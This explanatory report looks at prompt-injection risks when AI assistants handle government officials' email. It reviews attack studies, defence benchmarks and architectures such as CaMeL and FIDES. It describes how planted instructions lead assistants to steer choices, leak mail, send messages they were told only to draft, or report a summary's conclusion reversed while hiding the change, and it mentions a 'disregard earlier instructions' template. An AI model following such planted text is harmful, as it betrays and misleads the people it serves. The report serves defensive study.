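Suppose a conference organiser wants the deputy minister to attend. The organiser knows nothing about her diary, but adds instructions for AI assistants to the event's web page. Assistants already suggest options, relate them to the user's needs and offer further help, and the instructions steer how they do all three. Her assistant can then point out that the event falls between two meetings in the same city, mention that an envoy she has been trying to reach will speak there, and offer to prepare her travel plan. These details may all be true,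 but the assistant is using them to serve the organiser.

Wang and colleagues tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the assistant and six language models playing the users. Each of the 144 scenarios offered three options. The seller's option always met the user's basic requirements but was sometimes worse than the others. The researchers compared neutral content from the seller with content that included all three kinds of instruction. In each of three test environments, every simulated user chose the seller's option more often when the content included the instructions. The average increases were 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points. A further test suggested that accurately linking the option to the user's needs was more persuasive than adding detail.

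Simulated users may be easier to persuade than an experienced private secretary, so these figures don't predict how often a minister would give in. The method is still hard to defend against. Blocking the routes by which data could leave doesn't stop it, because the seller never receives any private data, and asking the user to approve the decision doesn't help if the advice has already persuaded her. The company that runs the assistant could do the same more easily, because it writes the assistant's standing instructions. As Wang and colleagues note, earlier research found that assistants with a promotional goal could influence what people chose to buy.

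### Courts, foreign laws and old conversations

Governments can often get data from a provider by asking for it. In the Storm-0558 investigation, the hackers had rented a server from an American company, and US authorities used a legal order to obtain a copy of the server's disk within five days of the State Department's first call to Microsoft. US authorities could use the same power to obtain a foreign ministry's data from an American provider's servers.

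A foreign government may be able to obtain officials' data from the provider even if the servers are in the officials' own country. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, a company subject to US jurisdiction must hand over data it controls in response to a valid order, wherever it stores the data. The company can challenge some orders, but a court can forbid it to tell the customer. Other countries have their own powers to compel companies, so the choice of provider partly determines which governments could demand the data.

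Diplomats have some protection that companies lack. The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes an embassy's archives and documents inviolable "wherever they may be". A government could argue that this covers its embassy's mail on a foreign server, but it would first have to find out that the company had been ordered to hand the mail over. This rule protects diplomatic missions, so it gives less protection to the mailbox of a deputy minister working in her own capital.

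Encryption helps less with an assistant than with stored mail. A ministry can encrypt its archive with a key that the host doesn't have, so the host can hand over only scrambled text. But a model can't write a brief from scrambled text, so the provider's computers have to process the mail in readable form, at least for a short time.

How much a court or a thief can get then depends on retention, meaning how long the provider keeps each request. If the deputy minister makes 20 requests a day and each one copies eight items, a provider that keeps them for 30 days holds:

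20 × 8 × 30 = 4,800 copies

Many of the provider's copies would duplicate emails still in the official's mailbox, but some would be of emails she has since deleted. If the provider kept nothing, it could hand over only what it was processing at the time. Short retention leaves less evidence for investigating an attack, though, and it doesn't protect against a stolen token, because the token gives access to the mailbox itself.

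A court order can also override a company's promise to delete data. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, and this obligation lasted until September. OpenAI said the order did not cover its Enterprise product or customers with a zero-retention agreement, but officials with personal subscriptions had no such exemption.

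Prosecutors have also begun to use chats as evidence. In the OpenAI employee's case, they cite questions about building a recorder, which they say he asked through his wife's ChatGPT account. The case shows that a conversation with an assistant can appear in a court file within weeks. Because OpenAI was the alleged victim, it doesn't show how readily the company would hand over other users' chats.

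### Commercial cloud, government cloud or the ministry's own servers

A ministry can buy an assistant that runs on a company's ordinary servers or on servers the company reserves for government customers, or it can run the model on its own machines.

| Arrangement | Risks it removes or reduces | Risks it leaves or adds |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial cloud | Servers that the ministry forgets to update or lacks the staff to watch | The provider's employees, keys and subcontractors; foreign legal orders; a target that attracts the best attackers |
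| Government cloud | Some exposure to other customers; staff without clearance; storage abroad, if the contract forbids it | The same company, often with shared software and login systems; foreign orders, if the company is foreign; possibly later updates |
| Self-hosting | The model provider's access to mail and stored chats; most foreign orders | The ministry's own mistakes; dependence on a few specialists; often a less capable model |

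The table omits attacks by crafted email because none of the three arrangements removes that risk. Even a model run in the ministry's own building reads emails that strangers send to the deputy minister.

The Storm-0558 intrusion is a strong argument against trusting any single cloud company, and buying a government product doesn't fully solve the problem. The State Department had paid for a licence designed for government agencies, which gave it the log it used to detect the hackers but didn't keep them out. The intrusion is a weaker argument against clouds in general, because the Board found that other large providers already had protections against key theft that Microsoft lacked.

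Self-hosting would have avoided some of the other thefts. Context.ai says the intrusion didn't affect its business product, which runs on customers' own systems. But a self-hosted assistant still needs connectors, and a ministry that installed postmark-mcp on its own server would still have leaked its outgoing mail. An organisation that runs its own systems also has to replace its own keys. The Greek organisation that Vapor Panda stole from had apparently not changed the keys in its mail directory since 2022.

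The term "self-hosted" can also mislead. Balakrishnan's assistant runs on a computer he owns, but it still sends the text to Anthropic's model. A ministry that wants to keep its mail from a model provider has to run the model itself, and a small ministry may not have the people to do that safely. If a small ministry's mail is already with a large cloud company, an assistant from the same company gives attackers fewer new places to break into than a start-up's product would. For a larger ministry whose main worry is a foreign government's legal powers, self-hosting is the better choice, provided it can pay for a security team like the one that wrote Big Yellow Taxi.

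## How often do attacks succeed against current models and filters?

In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) attacked an AI agent through a live Gmail inbox and succeeded in 2% to 20% of cases, depending on the model. Many defenses stop nearly all attacks in standard tests, but attackers who studied a defense and adapted to it have pushed success rates above 90%.

### Training the model and screening its mail

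Developers have two main ways to stop an email from fooling a model. One is to train the model on many tasks in which retrieved text contains a planted instruction, so that it becomes more likely to follow the user's instruction and less likely to obey the planted one. Meta SecAlign, a version of Meta's Llama, is a much-tested public example.

The other is a classifier that reads each email before the model does and scores how much it looks like an attack. If the score passes a threshold, the software withholds the email from the model. Some classifiers are small programs trained on examples of attacks and ordinary text. Others, usually called judges, are full language models instructed to look for injections. A judge catches more attacks but costs more to run on every message.

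Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more genuine mail. In a Microsoft contest described below, the organisers tuned each classifier to flag fewer than 5% of harmless emails. Even at that rate, an official who receives 200 emails a day could lose up to ten genuine ones, such as the protocol office's request for an arrival time.

### Scoring security and usefulness together

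Researchers measure how useful an assistant is as well as how secure it is, because one that refused to read any email would be secure but useless. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses three measures: the share of ordinary tasks the agent completes when nobody is attacking, the share it completes during an attack, and the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that achieve the attacker's goal.

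AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, became a standard test of this kind. It simulates an office workspace, the chat service Slack, travel booking and banking. The original version had 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, according to *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (Niu, Qu and colleagues, 2026).

AgentDojo's attacks follow a few fixed templates, and newer models may have seen the best-known ones in training. In tests by He and colleagues on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash without any added defense, a familiar template that tells the model to disregard its earlier instructions worked 1.5% of the time. Another template, which poses as a message from the user, worked 33% of the time. The low rate for the first template is weak evidence of how the model would handle a new attack.

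### Microsoft's contest to fool an email assistant

To collect more varied attacks, Microsoft and several partners invited the public to attack a simulated email assistant. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 839 people made 461,640 attempts between December 2024 and April 2025.

Each participant wrote an email, which the organisers added to a mailbox of invented messages. A simulated user then asked the assistant for a summary or asked it a question. To win, a participant needed an email that reached the model, got past the defences and made the assistant send a specified message to a specified address. At the hardest level, that message had to contain a profit forecast from someone else's email. Participants knew which defences they faced and learned which steps each attempt had passed, but they couldn't see the assistant's answers.

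The table gives first-phase results for that hardest level, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the assistant's model. The last column shows the share of teams that eventually succeeded, among those that tried.

| Defense | How it works | Teams that beat it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shield | Microsoft's classifier scores the text of the email | 60% |
| Spotlighting | The software marks retrieved text and tells the model not to obey it | 53% |
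| TaskTracker | A probe checks the model's internal numbers for signs that the emails have changed its task | 44% |
| Judge | A language model looks for injected instructions | 32% |
| All of them | An attack has to get past every defense at once | 17% |

Some teams beat every defense, including all of them combined. Teams that got past the classifier had failed an average of 89 times before their first success, and teams that got past the judge had failed an average of 506 times. These averages cover several levels and leave out teams that never succeeded.

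Single attempts rarely worked. In the first phase, around 3,000 of about 371,000 passed every step, which is less than 1%. One reason is that wording strong enough to make the model act also tends to trigger the filter. The model used its sending tool in response to 19% of the emails that the defenses caught, but only 4% of those they missed.

The organisers then strengthened the defenses and reopened the contest for five weeks. This time nobody beat the full set of defenses on GPT-4o-mini. That is the best evidence for combining filters, though the second phase drew only about 91,000 attempts and the organisers had made so many changes at once that they couldn't tell which helped. The attackers had improved too. Prompt Shield's original version caught 60% of the first phase's working attacks but only 43% of the second's, while the judge still caught 97%.

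The contest emails also worked on models that their writers had never targeted. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them without the filters, and they succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-5 mini and 23% of the time against GPT-5 with extended reasoning. In earlier tests of agents, attacks on GPT-5 had succeeded no more than 0.2% of the time. The researchers also had a language model rewrite the emails to tell the assistant to delete calendar events instead, and 45% of these worked on GPT-4o.

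Another experiment tested new attacks instead of replaying old ones. GPT-5.4 wrote 500 emails based on techniques from the contest, without any feedback on what worked. The emails succeeded 18% of the time against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2.

### Attackers who adapt to the defense

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere attacked 12 defenses. Most of these had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks, but the researchers got past most of them more than 90% of the time. Some of the 12 protect against jailbreaks, but most deal with prompt injection.

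The study used attack methods that other researchers had already developed. An automated attacker tries a text and uses the defended system's response to improve its next attempt. The study also included an online competition with more than 500 human participants. On a selected set of cases, the automated attacker succeeded 69% of the time, while at least one participant succeeded in every case.

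Adapted attacks usually succeeded against both of the main defenses. Meta SecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive search raised it to 96%. Three classifiers, including Google's commercial Model Armor, let through more than 90% of adapted attacks, and a fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. Many of the successful texts resembled routine office procedure, so a classifier strict enough to stop them would also have blocked more ordinary mail.

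A fixed test set misleads because it contains only known attacks, and a model or classifier can learn to recognise these and still be vulnerable to new ones. Nasr and colleagues argue that no experiment can prove a defense secure, and that researchers can at most try hard to break it and fail.

The attackers in these tests had advantages that a stranger emailing a minister would lack. They had plenty of computing power, could make many attempts, and, in the tests of classifiers, could see the classifier's confidence score for each attempt. The researchers allowed this deliberately, to measure how strong the defenses were rather than how long a typical criminal would keep trying. An intelligence service could get some of the same advantages by running its own copy of the defense.

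An attack's success rate can depend more on the attacker than on the defense. Fixed attacks succeeded against Meta SecAlign 2% of the time, but the rate rose to 32% when Microsoft's researchers replayed the contest emails against it. He and colleagues reached 25% with their own adaptive attack, which allowed up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases, and Nasr's team reached 96%. A success rate advertised by a provider is therefore of little use without a description of the attacker.

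Nasr and colleagues also doubt that stacking filters solves the problem, which seems to conflict with the results from the second phase of Microsoft's contest. The two are compatible if the full set of filters made attacks much harder but not impossible, and participants ran out of time or interest. A spy has more reason to keep trying than a contestant who can move on to an easier level.

### Agents with live accounts

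Zhao and colleagues tested how agents behave outside a simulation. They installed OpenClaw on a rented server and connected it to a Gmail inbox, chat services, files and a small cryptocurrency wallet, all under their control. They tried 169 attacks on each of five models. The 50 email attacks combined ten ways of presenting an instruction with five goals, such as forwarding a summary of the user's recent private mail to an outsider.

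| Model | Email attacks that succeeded | Attacks through local files | All 169 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2% | 0% | 10.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 6% | 12% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 20% | 34% | 27.2% |
| GLM-5 | 6% | 50% | 27.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 30% | 29.6% |

The better models clearly help, but the percentages are imprecise. Claude's 2% is one successful attack in 50, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 10%. The test also used a fixed set of emails, so an attacker who adapted them to Claude might have succeeded more often.

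Attacks sent through group chats succeeded every time, on every model. Zhao and colleagues traced this to OpenClaw's own software, which labelled messages from anyone in the group as the user's. No model could be expected to resist an attacker whose messages are labelled that way. An official who adds her assistant to a WhatsApp group should therefore check how it labels other members' messages, whatever model it uses.

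The team also built a defense that screens text and checks tool calls before they run. It stopped every attack on GPT-5.3-Codex and interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls during ordinary work. But the team wrote some of its rules with these attacks in mind and tested it on the same fixed set, and they don't claim it would protect against other attacks.

### A summary that reverses a decision

Most tests count an attack as successful only if the agent takes an action, such as sending a message. Niu and colleagues also included attacks that manipulate what the user reads. They tested OpenClaw and two related programs with five models, using simulated Google services. Across 406 tasks, some involving malicious add-ons or leaked passwords, attacks succeeded between 20% and 70% of the time.

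In 100 of these tasks, the user asks the agent to work with a document or email that contains hidden instructions. On OpenClaw, these attacks succeeded 17% of the time with Claude Opus 4.6 and between 58% and 67% with the other four models. Claude also did best in LivePI, where the rate was only 2%, but the tasks were different, and here the user had specifically asked the agent to use the attacker's document.

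In 20 of the 100 cases, the document records a decision and ends with an instruction for the assistant to report the opposite without disclosing that it has done so. Suppose the deputy foreign minister asks for a summary of a long fisheries report that advises her to reject the embassy's quota. If the attack works, the assistant tells her that the report advises accepting it. Blocking outgoing messages or checking tool calls would not prevent this. She could find the error by reading the report, but she asked for a summary because she didn't have time to read it.

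Another 20 tasks test whether the agent will send an email it was asked only to draft. The user asks the agent to write a reply and save it for review, but the document says the work isn't complete until the recipient has the reply. If the agent believes this and its access token allows sending, it sends the email.

SeClaw, one of the three programs, uses a guard model to check incoming text. On the kinds of attack the guard was supposed to catch, SeClaw's average success rate across the five models was only six percentage points lower than OpenClaw's. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, hidden-instruction attacks succeeded more often on SeClaw (71%) than on OpenClaw (58%). Niu and colleagues conclude that buyers have to test a program and a model together, because a protection that works with one model may not work with another.

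### Checking the reason for a tool call

AttriGuard, a defense that He and colleagues built, checks whether commands in retrieved material caused the agent's tool calls, rather than trying to recognise suspicious text. Each time the agent proposes a call, AttriGuard reruns that step with a version of the material that another language model has rewritten to keep the facts and weaken anything that sounds like a command. If the agent no longer proposes roughly the same call, the original call probably came from a command in the material, and AttriGuard blocks it.

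In the example of the supposed journalist, the deputy minister asks her assistant for a brief on Thursday's meeting. The assistant reads his email requesting her briefing note and proposes to send him the file. In the second run, the assistant is told only that a journalist would like the note. Preparing the brief doesn't require sending anything to a journalist, so the assistant doesn't propose to send the file this time, and AttriGuard blocks the first attempt.

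The next table compares AttriGuard with three other defenses on AgentDojo, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The adaptive attackers could make up to 200 attempts per case and see how the defense responded.

| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Fixed attacks that succeeded | Cases that adaptive attackers won |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 17% | Not tested |
| PIGuard, a classifier | 35% | 0.9% | 52% |
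| PromptArmor, a language model that removes instructions | 54% | 0.5% | 30% |
| MELON, which compares the agent's actions in two runs | 54% | 0.3% | 82% |
| AttriGuard | 67% | 0% | 7% |

PIGuard blocked nearly all the fixed attacks but also stopped the agent from doing much of its ordinary work. MELON had almost perfect results until the attackers adapted. AttriGuard did best on every measure here. On Llama 3.3, though, the agent completed 54% of ordinary tasks with AttriGuard, against 60% with no defense, and adaptive attacks still succeeded in 10% of cases. The researchers also used a stricter setting against the adaptive attacks than when they measured usefulness. The extra checks raised the average task time on Gemini from 11 seconds to 32.

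All the successful attacks on AttriGuard made the agent visit a particular website. An agent looking for information might reasonably do that, so the attacker could replace the command with a mention that the site had more details. The address in the test carried no private data. But in ShadowLeak, opening a web address leaked the data, so a mail assistant shouldn't treat visits to unfamiliar sites as harmless.

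AttriGuard also has gaps by design. It checks only tool calls, so it would miss a summary that reports the opposite of what was decided, and its developers left such attacks out of their tests. They also excluded cases in which the user hands over control, such as by telling the agent to do everything on a list that an outsider can edit. If the deputy minister tells her assistant to do whatever the protocol office's email asks, she also authorizes whatever a forged version of that email asks.

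### What developers publish about their newest models

None of these tests covered Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading models in December 2026. Developers test new models themselves and publish some of the results in system cards, the reports that accompany a release. The figures for earlier models in the same families suggest steady progress, but few can be compared fairly between companies.

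Attack success rates are most comparable when they come from the same company's test. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's system card, reports that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5 and 2.09% of the time against the older Claude Opus 4.8. These rates don't predict how often an email would fool an assistant that manages a calendar.

Attack success rates can vary widely by task, even for the same model. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, as VentureBeat reports, an attack in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, with extended reasoning on and no added safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks in a chat rarely worked in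 OpenAI's tests, but attacks through tools and outside content, which are the main concern for an assistant with inbox access, worked more often.

An outside test that several companies use is a better basis for comparing their models. The security firm Gray Swan has one, built from a public competition with 1.8 million attack attempts. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on this prompt-injection benchmark. Gray Swan keeps most of the attacks secret to stop developers from training on them, so a ministry can't rerun the test. A ministry choosing an assistant should ask for results from email tests in which attackers adapted to the finished product and could try many times.

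### Two hundred emails

A low success rate per email offers limited comfort when another email costs almost nothing to send. For *n* independent attempts that each succeed with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success follows the same formula as the chance of a breach among several companies:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Suppose *p*, the chance that a single email succeeds, is 0.5%. The chance that 200 emails all fail is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success. A better model still helps a lot. If it lowers *p* to 0.05%, the chance of at least one success in 200 emails falls to about 10%.

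Real attempts aren't independent, so the formula can be far off. In Anthropic's test of Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt had a 17.8% chance of success. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have about an 86% chance of at least one success in ten tries, and would be nearly certain to succeed well before 200. The measured figure after 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. This is probably because some situations are much harder to attack than others, so an attacker who has failed many times is likely facing a hard one. For example, if *p* is 1% for half of all officials and zero for the rest, the average is still 0.5%, but the chance that at least one of 200 emails succeeds against a randomly chosen official is 43% instead of 63%.

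Attackers can learn from earlier attempts. If each of an attacker's first 100 emails has a 0.5% chance of succeeding, and what he learns raises this to 1.5% for the next 100, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. Officials in one ministry often use the same assistant with the same settings, so an email that works against one official's assistant has a good chance of working against others. As a result, a ministry may see no successful attacks for months and then several in one morning.

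A ministry can't tell how many attempts an attacker has made by counting the suspicious emails it receives. The attacker can subscribe to the same AI assistant the minister uses, fill a mailbox with invented diplomatic correspondence and practise there. Her office would then see only one email, because the hundreds of failed attempts would have been made in his own account.

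## Which designs limit the harm when the model is fooled?

Some designs can stop a fooled assistant from sending private mail to a stranger, because ordinary software checks each action against rules that the attacker's text can't change. In several tests, the strictest designs stopped every forbidden action. They also block some legitimate work, and none of them can detect a false summary.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* advises designers to assume that an attacker can cause "anything that an agent can do in response to a user prompt". For the deputy foreign minister's assistant, that means listing every action its tools allow and working out which ones a stranger's email could still trigger.

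### Giving up one of three abilities

The simplest protection is to remove one part of the lethal trifecta of private data, outsiders' text and a way to send data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a rule for developers. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these abilities in any one session:

- processing text from untrusted sources
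- reaching private data or sensitive systems
- changing something or communicating with the outside world

The last ability is broader than its counterpart in the trifecta because it includes changes such as deleting an appointment. If a task needs all three abilities in one session, meaning without restarting from an empty context window, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent.

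Meta uses an email bot as an example. The bot could read mail only from trusted senders, but then it couldn't read most of a deputy minister's correspondence. It could work without access to private data, but then it couldn't prepare her for a meeting. The remaining option is to let it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. A foreign ministry could accept this version if the restriction covered every way data can leave, including the images in an assistant's answers that EchoLeak used.

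An agent can also change its abilities during a session. The assistant could look up the ambassador's web profile, then lose web access for the rest of the session before opening the deputy minister's mailbox. Any instruction on the web page would still be in the context window and could distort her brief. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't prevent misinformation in an answer, and that a user may approve a harmful action without reading it.

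### Separating the mail from the decisions

The Rule of Two applies to an assistant as a whole. A developer can also divide the assistant so that one part reads a stranger's email and another decides what to do. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways to do this. In all six, untrusted text that a model has read must not be able to trigger a harmful action.

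| Pattern | How it works | What an instruction hidden in an email could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model matches the request to a fixed list of commands and never reads the results | Nothing, but the assistant can't summarise mail either |
| Plan, then execute | The model chooses its tool calls before it reads any mail | Change the text of a message, or a recipient the plan left open |
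| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a tightly limited answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about that document |
| Dual model | One model plans without reading mail, and another reads mail without having any tools | Falsify whatever the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a short program before it reads any mail, and other software runs it | Change the data passing through the program |
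| Context minimisation | The software removes text, such as the user's request, once the model has used it | Affect any step in which the email is still present |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think fixed plans, fixed programs and the dual-model design would rarely make an assistant with email and calendar access less useful, because a stranger's email shouldn't normally decide which actions the assistant takes or in what order. If the deputy minister asks it to tell her regular contacts that she'll be away, it can plan both steps, finding the contacts and writing to each of them, before it knows who they are.

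A fixed plan protects the order of the steps better than their content. Suppose an official asks the assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants. The plan is to read the email, search the official's mailbox and reply. An instruction hidden in the email could make the assistant search for something more sensitive and conceal it in the reply, without departing from the plan.

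Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable security guarantees while it depends on current kinds of language model. They recommend building assistants that can do fewer things. A ministry might accept these limits more readily than a consumer would, since much of a private office's work follows set procedures.

### A planner that never reads the mail

The dual-model design comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. It has a privileged model, which can use tools, and a quarantined model, which can't. Ordinary software called the controller passes material between them. If the deputy minister asks for a summary of her latest email, the design works like this:

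1. The controller gives her request to the privileged model, which asks for the latest email.
2. The controller fetches the email and stores it under a name such as VAR1. It tells the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of VAR1. The controller gives the email itself to the quarantined model, which writes the summary.
4. The controller stores the summary as VAR2, again without showing it to the privileged model.
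5. The privileged model asks the controller to display VAR2, and the deputy minister reads the summary.

An instruction in the email reaches only the quarantined model, which has no tools to carry it out. The controller may pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model only if the controller can verify that the answer is harmless, for example because the answer comes from a fixed list of categories.

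Willison called his own proposal "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and one programming mistake could let an outsider's text reach the privileged model. The quarantined model's output could also fool the user, for instance by encoding private data as a meaningless-looking string, with instructions to paste it into a website.

Researchers at Google DeepMind identified another weakness in the design, according to Willison (2025) in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. In their example, a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model never sees the notes, but the quarantined model has to get the address from them. An attacker who can add text to the notes can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then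 follows its plan correctly but sends the document to the attacker.

### Labels that travel with the data

To prevent this, the software must track where the address came from. Information-flow control does this with labels, an idea Dorothy Denning set out mathematically in 1976. One label records whether the data is trusted, and another lists the people who may read it.

When the assistant combines several items, the result inherits the restrictions of all of them. It is trusted only if every item was trusted, and a person may read it only if she was allowed to read every item:

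readers(result) = readers(item 1) ∩ readers(item 2) ∩ … ∩ readers(item *n*)

The symbol ∩ means the names that appear on both lists. Suppose the deputy minister and an embassy secretary are allowed to read an email, while the deputy minister and her desk officer are allowed to read a briefing note. Only the deputy minister is allowed to read a summary that draws on both.

Before the assistant sends anything, a separate program checks two conditions:

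- Every recipient is among the data's permitted readers.
- The decision to send did not come from untrusted text.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) explains why the software must check both who is allowed to read a message and the source of the decision to send it. If it checked only the readers, an attacker could still make the assistant send people things they are allowed to see. For example, an email from an embassy might prompt it to reply "agreed" to the embassy's proposal, which would reveal no secret but could commit the government. Checking only the source of the decision would still let the assistant leak data by mistake.

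In Microsoft's example of such a mistake, Alex asks an assistant to deal with his unanswered mail. Priya has emailed him a preview of the quarterly sales figures, and Marco has emailed to ask about sales. The assistant might answer Marco with the figures, although he isn't entitled to see them yet. If each email carries a label listing its permitted readers, only Alex may read a reply that draws on both, so the software stops it from going to Marco. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the reply could go out automatically.

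Applied strictly, the rule would also stop the deputy minister from deliberately sharing a document with someone new. Microsoft's sample policy for its Teams chat service therefore makes an exception. It allows any message if the decision to send it came from trusted text, assuming that the user meant to share the data. If the decision came from untrusted text, the policy allows the message only when every recipient has permission to read its contents. Otherwise, the assistant has to ask the user. An attacker can't use the exception, because his text would make the decision untrusted. But the model might misunderstand a genuine request, and the exception would then allow the mistaken message.

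### Sending Thursday's agenda with CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, combined labels with the dual-model design in a system called CaMeL (*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). Its planner model writes the whole plan in advance as a short program in a restricted form of the programming language Python. Software called the interpreter runs the program and labels every value. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the interpreter then checks a policy before each tool call.

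Suppose the deputy minister types, "send Thursday's agenda to the ambassador's office, using the address in their latest email", but a stranger posing as the embassy has recently emailed her his own address.

1. The planner model reads her sentence and nothing else. It writes a program to fetch the agenda, find the latest email from the ambassador's office, extract an address from it and send the agenda to that address.
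2. The interpreter fetches the agenda from the ministry's shared folder. Its label lists the permitted readers as the deputy minister's staff and the ambassador's office, at the address the ministry has on file.
3. The interpreter retrieves the stranger's email and labels it as coming from outside.
4. The quarantined model reads the email and returns the stranger's address. The interpreter accepts only text in the form of an email address, so the model can't return an instruction instead.
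5. The interpreter gives the address the same label as the email it came from.
6. The program reaches the command to send. The policy check finds that the address came from an outsider and doesn't belong to a permitted reader. The interpreter refuses to send the agenda, or asks the deputy minister first.

The stranger completely fooled the quarantined model, but the agenda did not leave the ministry. With only the dual-model design, the assistant would have sent the agenda at step 6.

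If the email had contained the address already on file, the check would have allowed the message. It would have blocked the message if a genuine embassy secretary had written from a new address, because the labels don't distinguish her from the stranger. The request for the minister's arrival time raises the same problem. CaMeL handles it by blocking the message, which is the safer error.

The list of permitted readers matters most when the attacker actually works at the embassy. Suppose the deputy minister asks the assistant to send the ambassador's office "the document they asked for", but the embassy's email names her confidential briefing note instead of the agenda. The assistant should refuse even though the address is genuine and on file, because the ambassador's office isn't among the note's permitted readers.

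CaMeL can also keep emails from a model provider. Extracting an address is easier than writing a plan, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on the ministry's own computers. As Willison points out, the company that runs the planner would then receive the deputy minister's requests but none of the emails.

### How much work the checks prevent

CaMeL's protection depends on rules that someone must write and maintain, and strict rules block a lot of ordinary work, as Choi and colleagues' tests showed. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports that switching on CaMeL's policy checks halved the share of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

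Some of this loss is avoidable. CaMeL normally detects that a plan breaks the rules only when it reaches the offending step, perhaps after several minutes of work. Nikolaou and colleagues add a check of the whole program before it runs. In one of their examples, which resembles the agenda case, a plan extracts an address from chat messages and then writes to it. Their software can reject such a plan, report which step broke the rule and request a new plan from the planner. In the deputy minister's office, the new plan might take the address from the ministry's contact list. But some values aren't available until the program runs, so the check also rejects some plans that would have been safe.

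Garby and colleagues show that CaMeL's tracking can also miss a secret that affects whether a step happens. If a plan changes a value only when a confidential figure is low, an unchanged value reveals that the figure is high. CaMeL relabels the value only when the change happens, so it wrongly treats the unchanged value as public. Outsiders would probably struggle to exploit this, because the planner doesn't read their text.

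An outsider can also influence which part of a plan the assistant carries out. Suppose the deputy minister tells the assistant to send the agenda if the embassy accepts the date, and a list of other dates if it doesn't. The embassy's email then determines which message the assistant sends. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, calls this branch steering, and its design doesn't prevent it. The damage is limited to the choices in the plan, so it depends on how much those choices differ.

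Garby and colleagues built an alternative with a computer-checked mathematical proof of protection against untrusted data. It completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does without its policy checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. In both failures, the plan had explicitly marked some untrusted data as trusted. The system allows this because some tasks are impossible without it, but the proof doesn't cover plans that do it.

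### FIDES, which plans one step at a time

CaMeL's planner has to write its program before the system reads the mail. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the planner read some results and use them to choose the next step. FIDES keeps a label for the planner's context window. If a new item would make that label more restrictive, FIDES stores the item and gives the planner only a name for it. The planner can still read ordinary trusted data directly.

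For example, the deputy minister might say, "If the embassy has asked to move Thursday's meeting, put the new time in my calendar." FIDES would fetch the embassy's email and hide it from the planner. The planner could have a quarantined model check whether the embassy wants to move the meeting and return only yes or no. If the answer was yes, the quarantined model would extract the new time, and the planner would pass it to the calendar without seeing it.

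A forged email could still produce a false "yes" and a false time. It couldn't make the planner forward her briefing note, because a one-word answer has no room for that instruction. The design works only if the ministry's policy lets the planner act on a yes-or-no answer from untrusted mail. Costa and colleagues consider that a reasonable exception, though they left it out of their main tests.

The planner may also request the whole email. Its context window then becomes untrusted, and the policy check blocks any consequential action it later attempts.

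Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using the benchmark's most effective fixed attack on that model. The percentages are the share of ordinary tasks each version completed when not under attack.

| Version | Successful attacks | Office tasks | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no checks | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary planner with policy checks | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
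| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

The policy checks stopped the attacks even with the ordinary planner. Hiding text from the planner mainly helped it do more work within the rules. Without the checks, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, because the planner could still read the hidden text and act on it.

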